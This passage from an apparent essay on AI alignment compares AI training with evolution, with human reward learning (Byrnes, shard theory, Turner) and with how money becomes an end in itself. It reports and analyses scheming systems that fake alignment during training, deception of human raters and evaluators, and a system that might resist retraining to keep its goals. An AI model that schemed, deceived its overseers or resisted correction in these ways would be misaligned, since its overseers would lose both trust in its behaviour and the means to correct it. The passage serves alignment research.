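- people with other long-term goals, who pursue fitness to gain power for those goals later

This version adds time and understanding, but selection still has to work through genes. Carlsmith then imagines selection acting directly on whole brains that can already represent all of these goals, ideally from the very beginning. He has no firm view on the outcome, but he says it becomes easier to imagine that people would have evolved to value something quite close to fitness, since they already care about having children and a flourishing family.

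If his intuition is right, the indirect route through genes and the late arrival of the concept explain much of the human gap. Ordinary AI training has neither feature. Selection in the thought experiment still acts only on results, as gradient descent does, and that similarity alone doesn't make a large gap likely.

People can pursue fitness as a means to another end. Someone who raises ten children to spread an ideology does as well under selection as someone who simply wants ten children. Carlsmith calls the AI counterpart a *schemer*, a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to understand how its training works, so the knowledge that might help a system adopt its developers' goal could also help it pretend to have that goal. Our ancestors could not have faked a goal of fitness in this way.

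Carlsmith compares predicting which goal training will reach to guessing which kind of restaurant is nearest. If there are 10 Mexican restaurants and 100 Chinese ones within ten miles of a house, the nearest is probably Chinese. Likewise, so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them may well be close to the goals the system already had. But earlier training has already moved the system towards the behaviour it rewards, which is like building the house in the Mexican part of town. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, and may not reach a scheming goal unless the steps towards it raise the reward. Overall, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer if developers used them to train a goal-directed system that understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than a human.

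### Which differences still hold in 2026

Each difference weakens a particular part of the argument from evolution, and newer ways of training and using AI have eroded some of them:

| Difference from evolution | Premise it weakens | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent changes the network itself | Training resembles selection in the relevant respects | Holds for weights, but not for what agents keep in notes |
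| Models have human concepts before developers reward them | Systems will probably not aim at the intended goal | Holds, but the same understanding makes scheming possible |
| Developers choose the data and rewards | Systems will probably not aim at the intended goal | Holds in part, since AI systems now write and grade some of the data |
| Feedback comes quickly | Training resembles selection in the relevant respects | Weaker for long tasks |
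| Learning isn't lost with each generation | Abilities will suddenly outgrow alignment | Mostly holds, but AI research by AI systems is another route to a jump |
| Developers can test and retrain | The gap between goals will have serious consequences | Holds while tests reveal how a system will really behave |

Pope wrote in 2023, when developers trained language models mainly to predict text and added a little reinforcement learning. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, and a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it receives a score. This is somewhat like evolution, because many inner steps pass between outer judgements. But a model that took 100,000 steps for each score would still take about 12,600 times fewer than Pope estimates a brain does. The model also starts its next attempt from the updated network, whereas evolution starts again with a newborn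 brain. Developers could score the reasoning as well as the result, but a model that loses reward for what it writes may just learn to leave things out.

Memory is a more serious challenge to the claim that training shapes the whole system. An agent that keeps notes can use what it learned last week without any change to its weights. It can also leave the notes for other agents, much as people pass on knowledge through culture. Gradient descent doesn't act on these notes, so a developer who tests an agent before it has any may not learn how it will behave after months of work. Byrnes thought it very plausible that AGI would learn constantly while in use, so that what it learned in the first few seconds of thinking about a problem would be essential to the next few.

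Pope thought a sudden acceleration could begin when AI systems contributed more to AI research than humans did, or when they gathered their own training data. He expected either to be gentler than the human jump and easier to study in advance. He also expected existing alignment methods to keep working. He compared eight of them with eleven recent advances in capability and predicted that no pair would interfere disastrously, though he wanted researchers to test this. His critic replies that all these methods and advances involved systems of roughly similar ability, so they are weak evidence about much more capable ones. Of the two possible triggers, Pope worried more about systems refining their own data, because a model gets its values far more from data than from its architecture.

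AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so the first of these routes is no longer hypothetical. That route could also bring back a process much more like natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a world in which AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power or other resources each design receives. The possible designs form a branching tree, and a design's fitness is its success in obtaining resources. Fitness doesn't have to rise over time in this model, but under some further assumptions the population comes to consist of the fittest designs it can reach.

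If a design gets more resources by deceiving human evaluators than it would through its real abilities alone, the model predicts selection for both ability and deception. People would still choose the criterion, as Pope emphasizes, but for a lineage of systems they no longer designed themselves. The paper suggests allocating resources by purely objective criteria instead of human judgement. This is possible for work that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof, but developers have no comparable test for honesty.

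## Learning within one lifetime as a closer comparison

Pope and several other writers prefer to compare AI training with learning within one lifetime, because gradient descent directly changes the network that produces the behavior. In their comparison, brain circuits that respond to food, warmth or a friendly face correspond to the training signal, and an adult's values correspond to the AI's learned goals. Evolution matters in this comparison only as the process that built the reward circuits.

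This comparison has more data behind it than the comparison with evolution, because every childhood is a separate training run on different experiences. The runs aren't fully independent, since most people have similar reward circuits and probably learn in similar ways.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes gives a detailed version of the comparison in *Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026. He argues that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. Early in life this "Learning Subsystem" produces useless output, such as twitches, and experience gradually makes it useful. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem", which contains rules that the genes specify, such as how to vomit, and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. A human's Steering Subsystem might reward high status and a squirrel's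 might reward burying nuts, so similar learning machinery ends up doing very different things.

This division raises a puzzle about how people come to care about abstract things. Genes can connect a detector for expanding dark shapes overhead to a mouse's escape circuits, because the brainstem has its own visual system. They can't connect fear to the idea of debt in the same way, because each brain learns that idea for itself and may store it in different neurons.

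Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Adam Marblestone explains them in the magazine Asterisk with the example of laughter. A baby laughs when someone tickles her because her steering part detects a little danger in a safe situation. An assessor learns which patterns of brain activity come before laughter. Years later it responds to a joke or an awkward meeting, so the inborn reaction is now attached to concepts that no gene encodes.

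Marblestone says that the theory is far from validated in its details, but some anatomy fits it. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that neuron types in the mouse brain are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex mostly repeats the same types. We would expect this if the deep regions hold many special-purpose rules and the cortex is a general learner. However, Byrnes inspired their framework and helped during the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

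In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that Tooby and Cosmides, among others, would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think the cortex contains inborn specialized mechanisms. If they are right, some human values are closer to adaptations than to products of learning, and a childhood has less in common with a training run. The fact that political attitudes are partly heritable doesn't necessarily support their view, because genes could affect politics by changing how a brain learns or what it finds rewarding, without encoding any political opinion.

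### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, builds a theory of human values on a similar picture of the brain. In this theory, past rewards create "shards", which are influences on decisions that certain situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose reward circuits respond when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard that favours plans involving friends.

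An adult has many shards, and they compete. When a thirsty child sees a juice pouch, her juice shard pushes her toward plans that end with drinking it, while another shard may push her toward sharing it with her brother. The theory predicts that people will care about many things, more strongly in some situations than in others, and that few will care mainly about activating their reward circuits.

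One critic says that most of the true claims in shard theory had already appeared under other names, and that the new claims are often confused. The theory also doesn't specify how many neurons make up a shard or how a researcher could find one, so it is hard to test on a brain or a network.

### Why a rewarded agent may not want reward

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not generally produce "reward optimizers". He uses the term for agents that get a lot of reward and reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

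His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network takes an action a in a situation s, receives a reward R, and the algorithm changes its weights θ by

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to that action and η is again the step size. A positive R makes the action more likely in similar situations, and doubling R doubles the step. But R is only a number in the update rule. The network doesn't have to represent it, and the formula contains nothing that makes the network want it.

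Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about trash and bins while it works, so the updates from the reward strengthen the connection between seeing trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its weights. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to press the button, because thoughts about pressing it have never led to reward.

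Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as tidying up. He cites natural selection as a counterexample to the assumption that selecting for something produces agents that want it. This is a sound use of evolution even if Pope is right that evolution is a bad guide to AI.

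Some algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume conditions that real agents do not meet, such as thorough exploration. An agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button in each training episode. Over 100,000 episodes, it has only about a 10% chance of ever pressing it. If the chance per episode is one in a thousand, the robot will press the button about 100 times by chance alone, and the reward makes each further press more likely.

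Turner therefore recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do. He expects the agent to refuse to press it by then, because a robot that wants to put trash away can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects trash.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world. He had also withdrawn the general claim, often used to summarize shard theory, that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it.

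The first change makes the comparison with people less direct, because Byrnes thinks brains do plan with a model of the world. He doesn't think they choose plans by calculating future reward, which would mean aiming at reward by design. He expects a brain-like AI to have some desire to trigger its own reward, other things being equal, but probably not one that overrides everything else it wants.

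### Drugs and pleasure machines

People who have never taken heroin rarely crave it, even though it would strongly activate their reward circuits. This fits Turner's account, in which reward does not motivate an agent that has never received it. People who do take heroin may come to want it intensely. Chen and Macosko describe how people with addictions give up activities they would normally find rewarding and put up with social isolation to keep using.

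Such a person may look like a pure reward optimizer, but usually wants a particular drug and often also wants to stop. Shard theory predicts such competing desires. But addiction counts against Turner's claim that an agent will foresee the change in its values and refuse it, since many people know what addiction does and try the drug anyway. An AI system might have better foresight or self-control, but the human evidence gives little reason to rely on that.

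A pleasure machine is a cleaner test. Many people would refuse a device that kept them in perfect bliss for life while they lay in a tank, because they would rather have the things that normally produce reward than the reward itself. Turner has noted that neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward circuits but don't arrange to have it done to themselves. Similarly, a mathematician would probably turn down a drug that made her feel as if she had solved a famous problem.

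Turner admits that people can still choose reward for its own sake in smaller decisions. He thinks most people would take the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He also accepts that some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly.

A refusal may itself come from the reward circuits. The thought of leaving your family for a tank feels awful now, so a brain that judges plans by how they feel when it considers them will reject the machine, however pleasant it would be later. Refusals are therefore good evidence that people don't try to maximize their total future reward, but much weaker evidence that their values no longer depend on reward.

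### Misaligned, but recognisably so

A mother who refuses the machine so that she can stay with her children values something other than her own brain's reward. If we treat that reward as the training objective, her values are an example of inner misalignment. One critic objects that reward circuits may have no objective beyond the behaviour they tend to produce. This objection matters less for AI, because developers write down the training objective.

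Still, her love for her children grew out of smiles, touch and conversation that her brain rewarded. Someone who knew her reward circuits and her history could have roughly predicted it. They would need both, because the same circuits can produce different tastes. Two children would learn to like different sweets if one got sugar only from lollipops and the other only from chocolate.

Turner also mentions blind people, who presumably miss any rewards that depend on sight. As far as he knows, they care about others as much as anyone else does. This suggests that human values can survive some changes to the reward function, though voices and touch may supply similar rewards.

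Pope finds the human case encouraging. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that we should try to give AI systems values by the same process that gives people theirs, because nobody can list everything that human values contain. Similarly, a painter who copies a painting by hand will match its appearance less accurately than a photograph would, but may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to ask for. Pope thinks AI training is already quite similar to human learning, since brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning added.

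His critics reply that a goal can be clearly connected to the reward and still be dangerous. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that a system rewarded for making people happy might drug them. Training can also reward deception, as when a robot hand trained on human ratings learned to hover in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding an object.

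Children can deceive their parents too, but people of similar ability usually catch one another often enough to make honesty worthwhile. Some critics conclude that human values stay cooperative only because people live among equals. Turner replies that what matters is which behaviour gets reinforced, and that developers have more control over this than parents do. But to use that control well, developers must be able to tell honest behaviour from a good imitation.

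### A reward for being liked

Chen and Macosko write that a powerful learning system "will ruthlessly optimize its objective function". Most people are not ruthless. Byrnes expects future AI to be ruthless, and has tried to explain why most people aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says he thinks the main cause is an unusual part of the human reward function, which he calls Approval Reward. He rejects shard theory as an explanation.

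Suppose you are talking to Zoe and each of you is paying attention to the other. Your brain rewards you if she seems pleased and punishes you if she seems upset. You come to want her to like you and what you do. The same circuit responds when you only imagine what she would think, so you can feel proud of being honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes believes such signals may occur thousands of times a day. They could explain how an 18-year-old can work towards becoming a doctor 15 years later, since the plan already makes her proud.

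Byrnes contrasts this with a trainer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following them, and to break them when it could get away with it. An ordinary reward function scores what an agent visibly does, whereas Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts, including thoughts about what to want. That is why people can crave sweets and wish they didn't. An agent without such a reward would generally want to keep its current desires, because keeping them helps to fulfil them.

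Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis. He suggests that a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the effect, but nobody has identified them. He also points to intelligent people who lack some of the usual social instincts. Their existence is reasonable evidence that kindness doesn't come automatically with intelligence, but it can't show that Approval Reward makes other people kind.

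In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the related view that people inherit mechanisms specialized for processing social rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution instead. If culture accounts for much of how people process social rules, an AI system's training environment might supply some of what Byrnes expects only a special reward function to provide.

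Even a successful copy of Approval Reward might not make a powerful AI system safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A system far more capable than people might see no realistic chance of getting caught, or might brainwash people into admiring it. But some people are guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, whom they can't manipulate into approving. Byrnes says he has gone back and forth on how serious the problem is.

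He also discusses Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel good when their friends feel good. He thinks this reward alone could lead a powerful system to put everyone on heroin drips. Approval Reward would discourage that by making the system respect what people want. Both rewards would have to apply to the right beings, since a system that cared about teddy bears as much as people would waste resources on them.

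### What language models have instead of drives

Byrnes says that an AI system based mainly on reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately add it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models are different because they begin by imitating text written by people who have that reward. A model that has learned to predict the next word can output that word directly, whereas a child who predicts what her mother will say still has to learn how to move her own tongue to say it. So a language model can pick up considerate habits without the rewards that produced them in people.

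Those habits may not last if reward later shapes more of what the model does. Byrnes argues that imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge, and that any method that can will make AI ruthless unless developers find a way to prevent it. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the limit he describes now looks doubtful, at least for systems that combine imitation with reinforcement learning. That doesn't mean such systems are ruthless. One commenter suggests that they might keep human-like goals from their early training while becoming much better at pursuing them.

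Early training on text also weakens one of Turner's reasons for doubting that AI systems will seek reward. A child grows fond of her friends long before she hears about reward circuits, but a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. It may think about how to get a high score and succeed, which would strengthen that way of thinking. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

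The timing and variety of reward differ too. A brain's reward circuits operate throughout life, whereas developers usually train AI systems on human preferences after a long period of training on prediction. Pope mentions an experiment that used such preferences throughout the earlier training, which makes the process more like a childhood. Chen and Macosko think AI systems may also need something like the brain's many opposing drives, because a few simple rewards specify too little.

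A language model has no inborn hunger or pain, and no body for them to protect. Byrnes doubts that intelligence requires a body, and gives the example of the poet Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life. But he warns that human social drives have always operated in people who grow up in human bodies, in a human culture and at human speed. The same rewards might therefore produce quite different values in an AI system.

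## How money comes to be wanted for its own sake

People aren't born wanting money. The psychologists Lea and Webley argue in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) that money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it. The desire for money must therefore grow out of other motives. How good an analogy this is for an AI system that acquires a goal of its own depends on whether the desire for money can later become independent of those motives.

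### Means that become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth lies in what it will buy. But he thought people associate money so strongly with the things it gets them that many come to desire it for itself. Their wish to own it may be stronger than their wish to use it, and may keep growing while their other desires fade.

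Mill thought life would be a poor thing if people could not come to enjoy what had once been only a means, so he did not see this as a malfunction. He hoped they would learn to love virtue in the same way. Unlike love of virtue, he thought, love of money can make a person harmful to others.

Mill discussed money because it seemed to contradict his claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He answered that for some people money becomes a part of happiness. G. E. Moore ridiculed this in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asked how actual coins could be part of a pleasant feeling. He accused Mill of erasing the difference between a means and an end.

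Moore's objection shows that the idea of a miser is ambiguous. A miser might want the pleasant feeling of being rich, in which case money is still a means to that feeling, even if he never spends it. Or he might want the money itself, and would refuse a drug that gave him the same feeling if taking it meant losing the money.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) named the change from means to end in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer depends on its seed. For example, a good craftsman can't bring himself to do shoddy work, even when his high standards cost him money. A businessman who has long been secure ruins his health for his plans. A miser may have learned thrift when he was poor and become more miserly after he no longer needed to save.

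Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full, and rats trained to take a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. But a habit can continue without desire. Mill observed that people may keep doing out of habit what they no longer want for itself, so someone who saves out of habit may not value money much.

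The psychologist William McDougall had raised another objection to this kind of theory, arguing that if practice turned skills into motives, people would have a powerful urge to walk and get dressed. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it, and that interests such as art and science last because nobody completes them. This might also help explain why people keep wanting money, since any fortune could be larger.

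### How value moves from food to a coin

Food is a *primary reinforcer*. A hungry animal will repeat whatever got it food, without having to learn that food is good. A *conditioned reinforcer* gains a similar power by accompanying a primary one. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes an early example from B. F. Skinner, in which a click that had accompanied food kept animals pressing a lever when no food came. Skinner thought money was an especially general conditioned reinforcer. Because it accompanies food, warmth and many other things, its effect doesn't depend on whether a person is currently hungry or cold.

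A rule from reinforcement learning shows how this could work. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from each situation, or state, s. When it moves from s to the next state, s′, it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent receives on that move. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate shifts, and the discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The expression in brackets is the *prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected and negative when worse. The method is called *temporal-difference learning* because it compares predictions made at successive times.

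Suppose an animal pulls a handle to get a coin, then puts the coin in a machine to get food. The food gives a reward of 1 and the coin gives 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the estimated values of being at the handle and of holding a coin both start at 0. On the first trial, the animal learns nothing from getting the coin, because the coin has no value yet. When the food arrives, the value of holding a coin rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second trial, the handle leads to a coin that now has value, so the value of being at the handle rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

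| Trial | Value of being at the handle | Value of holding a coin | Prediction error when food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.969 | 0.063 |
| After many trials | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Eventually the food is no surprise, because the agent expects it after getting a coin. But an unexpected coin in a situation with a value of 0 would now produce a prediction error of 0.9. Many learning algorithms use this error to strengthen whatever the agent has just done, so the agent learns to work for coins even though the reward for getting one has always been 0.

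### When coins stop buying food

Now suppose the machine keeps taking coins but gives no food. The value of holding a coin halves on each trial, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The value of being at the handle starts to fall one trial later, from 0.9 to 0.675 and then 0.45. Under this rule, the animal may keep working for useless coins for a while, but it will lose interest.

Hoarding should weaken the value of coins too. If holding a coin leads only to more holding, each step multiplies its value by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.95 here, so the value halves in about 14 steps. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, halving takes about 700 steps. On this account, a person who saved money and never spent any would slowly stop caring about it, but occasional purchases would maintain its value.

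So temporal-difference learning alone doesn't produce the independence that Allport described. The rule changes the value estimate V but not the reward r, so no amount of pairing with food will make a coin rewarding in itself. Allport knew that conditioned responses usually die out unless something occasionally reinforces them, but he pointed out that a single accident or bereavement can leave a person with a lifelong phobia.

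A phobia can last partly because people avoid the experiences that would correct it. In a commentary published with Lea and Webley's article, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace describe dogs that learned to jump a hurdle to escape an electric shock. The dogs kept jumping vigorously long after the shocks had stopped. A dog that always jumps in time never learns that it could have safely stayed put. Kemp and Grace suggest that some workaholics similarly fear a poverty they may never have experienced. Their desire to earn could seem permanent even if it would fade once they stopped and nothing bad happened.

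### Chimpanzees with wages and a raccoon with coins

In experiments published in 1936, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to put poker chips into a vending machine. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a white chip bought one grape, while brass slugs fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the chimpanzees grabbed both equally eagerly. Within a few days they could all tell the two apart, and three females who scrambled for the chips never touched the slugs.

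Wolfe then gave the chimpanzees a machine with a weighted handle to lift. They worked for chips as readily as for grapes, although they could spend the chips only later, and they did no work for slugs. One, Velt, refused to work if he had to wait an hour before spending his chips. Two others, Moos and Bimba, would work for chips they couldn't use until the next day. Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle.

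Moos worked much less when he already had chips, which suggests that he wasn't simply greedy for them. When Wolfe gave him 30 at the start, he lifted the handle only 13 times, compared with at least 100 times almost every time he started with none. Other results also suggest that the chimpanzees valued chips for their uses. Thirsty animals chose red chips, which bought water, over chips that bought grapes. A yellow chip bought a ride back to the home cage, and a female named Bula rushed to use one when the experimenter put a white rat beside her.

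Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work among the evidence that chimpanzees can respond similarly to a token and the food it stands for. We would expect this from conditioned reinforcement, but an animal that simply understood what the chips were for might do the same. None of these results shows a chimpanzee wanting chips it knew were useless.

A possible exception is Trader, a capuchin monkey that another psychologist trained to exchange chips for food. Natural History reports that he sometimes handed over green chips for bread, which he wouldn't eat, and yellow chips that bought nothing. He usually did so after eating plenty of his favourite food. The article jokes that he liked making a deal for its own sake, but he may just have been playing.

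A raccoon trained by Keller and Marian Breland handled coins much like a miser. The Brelands, who had trained more than 6,000 animals, wanted it to put money in a piggy bank for a display. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that the raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin for food but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes. The rubbing got worse over time, although it never brought the raccoon any food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

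Learned value can't explain why the raccoons rubbed the coins, because dropping them was the quickest way to get food. If each second of delay multiplies the value of the coming food by 0.9, then 20 seconds of rubbing reduces that value to about 12%. Breland and Breland noticed that raccoons also rub and wash their food, which can remove the shell of a crayfish. They used the term "instinctive drift" for a trained behaviour gradually giving way to an inborn one. Pigs they had trained to carry large wooden coins began to drop the coins and root at them with their snouts. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food to live on. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

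The coin had been paired with food, so it probably triggered the raccoon's usual way of handling food rather than a desire for wealth. Such an animal can look as though it values a means for its own sake, even though neither reward nor a new goal explains its behavior.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley discuss two theories of why people want money. In Tool Theory, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. In Drug Theory, money also acts directly on motives that evolved for something else, as saccharin acts on the taste for sugar. Lea and Webley think both theories are partly right. They suggest that money gives people the illusion of satisfying instincts to trade favours and to play with small objects.

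Some of their evidence concerns how strongly people desire money. In a 1953 experiment, patients asked to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could held on for about 45 seconds. Urging or hypnosis increased this to about 75 seconds, and offering them five dollars to beat their record increased it to 110. However, this doesn't count against Tool Theory, since five dollars bought quite a lot at the time.

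Other findings are harder to explain by what money buys. British people remembered old coins as larger than identical coins that had been given new decimal names. People often pay attention to the number printed on their money and neglect the effect of inflation on its value. Young British adults thought it wrong to give their mothers money as a present, though a book token was much more acceptable. Lea and Webley argue that money would be the best present of all if it were only a tool for getting other things.

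Many of these findings don't show that anyone wants money for its own sake. A son may avoid giving his mother cash because of what it would imply about their relationship, and a shopper may ignore inflation because the arithmetic is tedious. In a critical comment published with the article, George Ainslie asked why an instinct for trade or play would make coins look larger. He thinks money excites people because it is a scarce prize, and that its usefulness makes it a more convincing prize than an arbitrary one.

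David Booth and Paul Bouissac preferred to explain the desire for money by an instinct for hoarding. Many animals store more food than they need, and Booth noted that laboratory rats will hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac cited patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex who compulsively collect things, which suggests that healthy brains restrain an urge to hoard. Russell Belk rejected the search for instincts and argued that people learn to want money the way they learn manners. Lea and Webley replied that, if this were so, people would not care so much more about money than about manners.

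Kemp and Grace proposed using frequent-flyer points to test Drug Theory, the idea that money acts partly as a drug. Points resemble money but buy much less, so if the theory is right, people should overvalue points even more than they overvalue cash. In a New Zealand survey, people offered a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points that were worth about NZ$12.50 in cheap tickets. This fits Drug Theory, but the respondents may not have known what the points would buy.

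In their comment *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), the philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett objected that the distinction between tools and drugs is too crude to tell us much about money, since it applies ambiguously even to sex, food and actual drugs. This is a serious problem for the comparison with AI. Lea and Webley count both Skinner's and Allport's accounts as drug theories, but Skinner's conditioned value depends on what money has brought, whereas Allport's motive no longer needs that support. And if coins satisfy an inborn urge to hoard or play, money is more like sucralose, a new object that triggers an old drive, than like a means that has become an end.

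### What brain imaging adds

By 2006, imaging studies had found that earning money, or expecting to earn it, activates some of the same dopamine pathways as drugs and other rewards. In one experiment, an immediate payment activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, even though it was a token for an online bookshop whose goods would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley consider this the opposite of what Tool Theory predicts, because a tool should be interesting only for the later rewards it brings.

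But in the coin example, an agent that gets no reward from money itself would show the same result. Once the agent has learned what a coin leads to, the prediction error occurs when the coin arrives, before any food. Kemp and Grace cite recordings that fit this pattern, in which single dopamine neurons responded to a signal that predicted a reward much as they did to the reward itself. Imaging is therefore good evidence that money has learned value, but someone who wants money as an end could show a similar response.

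Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe suggest that people have two learning systems. One, involving dopamine neurons and the striatum, learns habits through temporal-difference learning. The other, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, chooses actions by working out how to reach a goal. If they are right, a person can want money out of habit and as a means to a goal at the same time, and knowing that the money is useless may not end the habitual wanting straight away.

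### Three explanations of the miser

A man with more money than he could ever spend may live on almost nothing and keep saving, perhaps because money can meet needs he can't foresee. For example, he might have 100 coins and later need either medicine or a new roof, each equally likely and each costing 100 coins. If he buys one now, he has a 50% chance of being able to meet his need, but if he keeps the coins, he can meet it either way. He could also be using the money for status, as some of Lea and Webley's critics suggest, though not if he hides his wealth. Unforeseen needs explain his saving less well if his hoard grows as his remaining needs shrink, unless he misjudges the risks.

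He may instead have learned to value money because it brought him food and safety when he was young, and the thought of losing it still feels bad. This learned value would fade if he repeatedly found that money no longer got him anything, but that may never happen.

Money may have become a terminal goal for someone, in which case they would still want it even if they fully understood that it was useless and had learned this from plenty of experience.

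The three explanations make the same prediction as long as money works. To separate them, an experimenter would have to take away its usefulness, or make the miser an offer that secured everything money could do for him:

| Explanation | He learns that no money will ever buy anything again | He tries many times to spend it and fails | Someone offers to meet all his future needs in return for his fortune |
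|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible means | Stops saving once he believes it | No further change | Accepts if he trusts the offer |
| Learned value | Still feels some pull | The pull fades | Reluctant, but would miss the money less over time |
| Terminal goal | Keeps wanting money | Keeps wanting money | Refuses |

Habit could mislead the experimenter, because a man who has counted his coins every night for 40 years may keep counting them even if he no longer wants money. The experimenter could check for this by blocking the man's usual routine. If he was acting from habit, he would probably stop or fumble, but if he still wanted money, he would look for another way to get it.

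Currency collapses provide a partial version of the first test. Lea and Webley write that people lose interest in a collapsed currency very quickly, as Tool Theory predicts, though rarely completely, and some cling to worthless notes. But people in countries with high inflation usually remain keen to get dollars. Someone whose terminal goal was wealth would also abandon a worthless currency for one that still had value, so these cases show only that few people want particular pieces of paper for their own sake.

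The chocolate experiments come closer to ruling out future needs as a motive, but people who overearn because they work until they are tired don't necessarily want chocolate for its own sake. Mill and Allport may well have been right about some misers, though this evidence doesn't show how many.

If we treat the brain's inborn rewards as the training objective, a man who saves for unknown needs is not a case of inner misalignment. He saves because money is useful for many goals, and his own goals haven't changed. Learned value is a less clear case, because it can lead him to chase money that no longer brings any reward. But his mistake is about what money leads to, and experience would correct it. In the strict case of inner misalignment, an agent has a new goal that survives even when it understands the situation. This requires money to be a terminal goal, which is the explanation with the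 least direct evidence.

The distinction between learned value and a terminal goal may matter less for an AI system whose weights no longer change once it is in use. In the coin example, this is like setting α to 0. The coin would keep its value of 1, and the system might go on collecting coins no matter how often they failed to buy anything. By Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, that could count as inner misalignment even though the system did not want coins for their own sake. Further training in which coins bought nothing should remove the problem. But a system that did want coins for their own sake, and understood what such training would do to it, would have a reason to resist.

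## When an AI system treats a means as an end

Some writers on AI safety use money as an analogy for how a system's goals might change. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) calls one such change "motivation drift" and argues that whatever reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding to a person in its own right. This is how people learn to pursue money, and why some pursue wealth or collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. An AI system that learned the same way could acquire goals its designers never chose.

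One remedy is to write a fixed goal into the system's code. The system would then have to predict each action's consequences all the way to that goal, so no intermediate step could become a goal itself. Herd and colleagues argue that this makes another problem worse. As a system learns, its understanding of the world changes, and it may reinterpret a goal whose wording stays the same. A system told to make people happy might start with conventional methods and later decide that forcing heroin on them works better.

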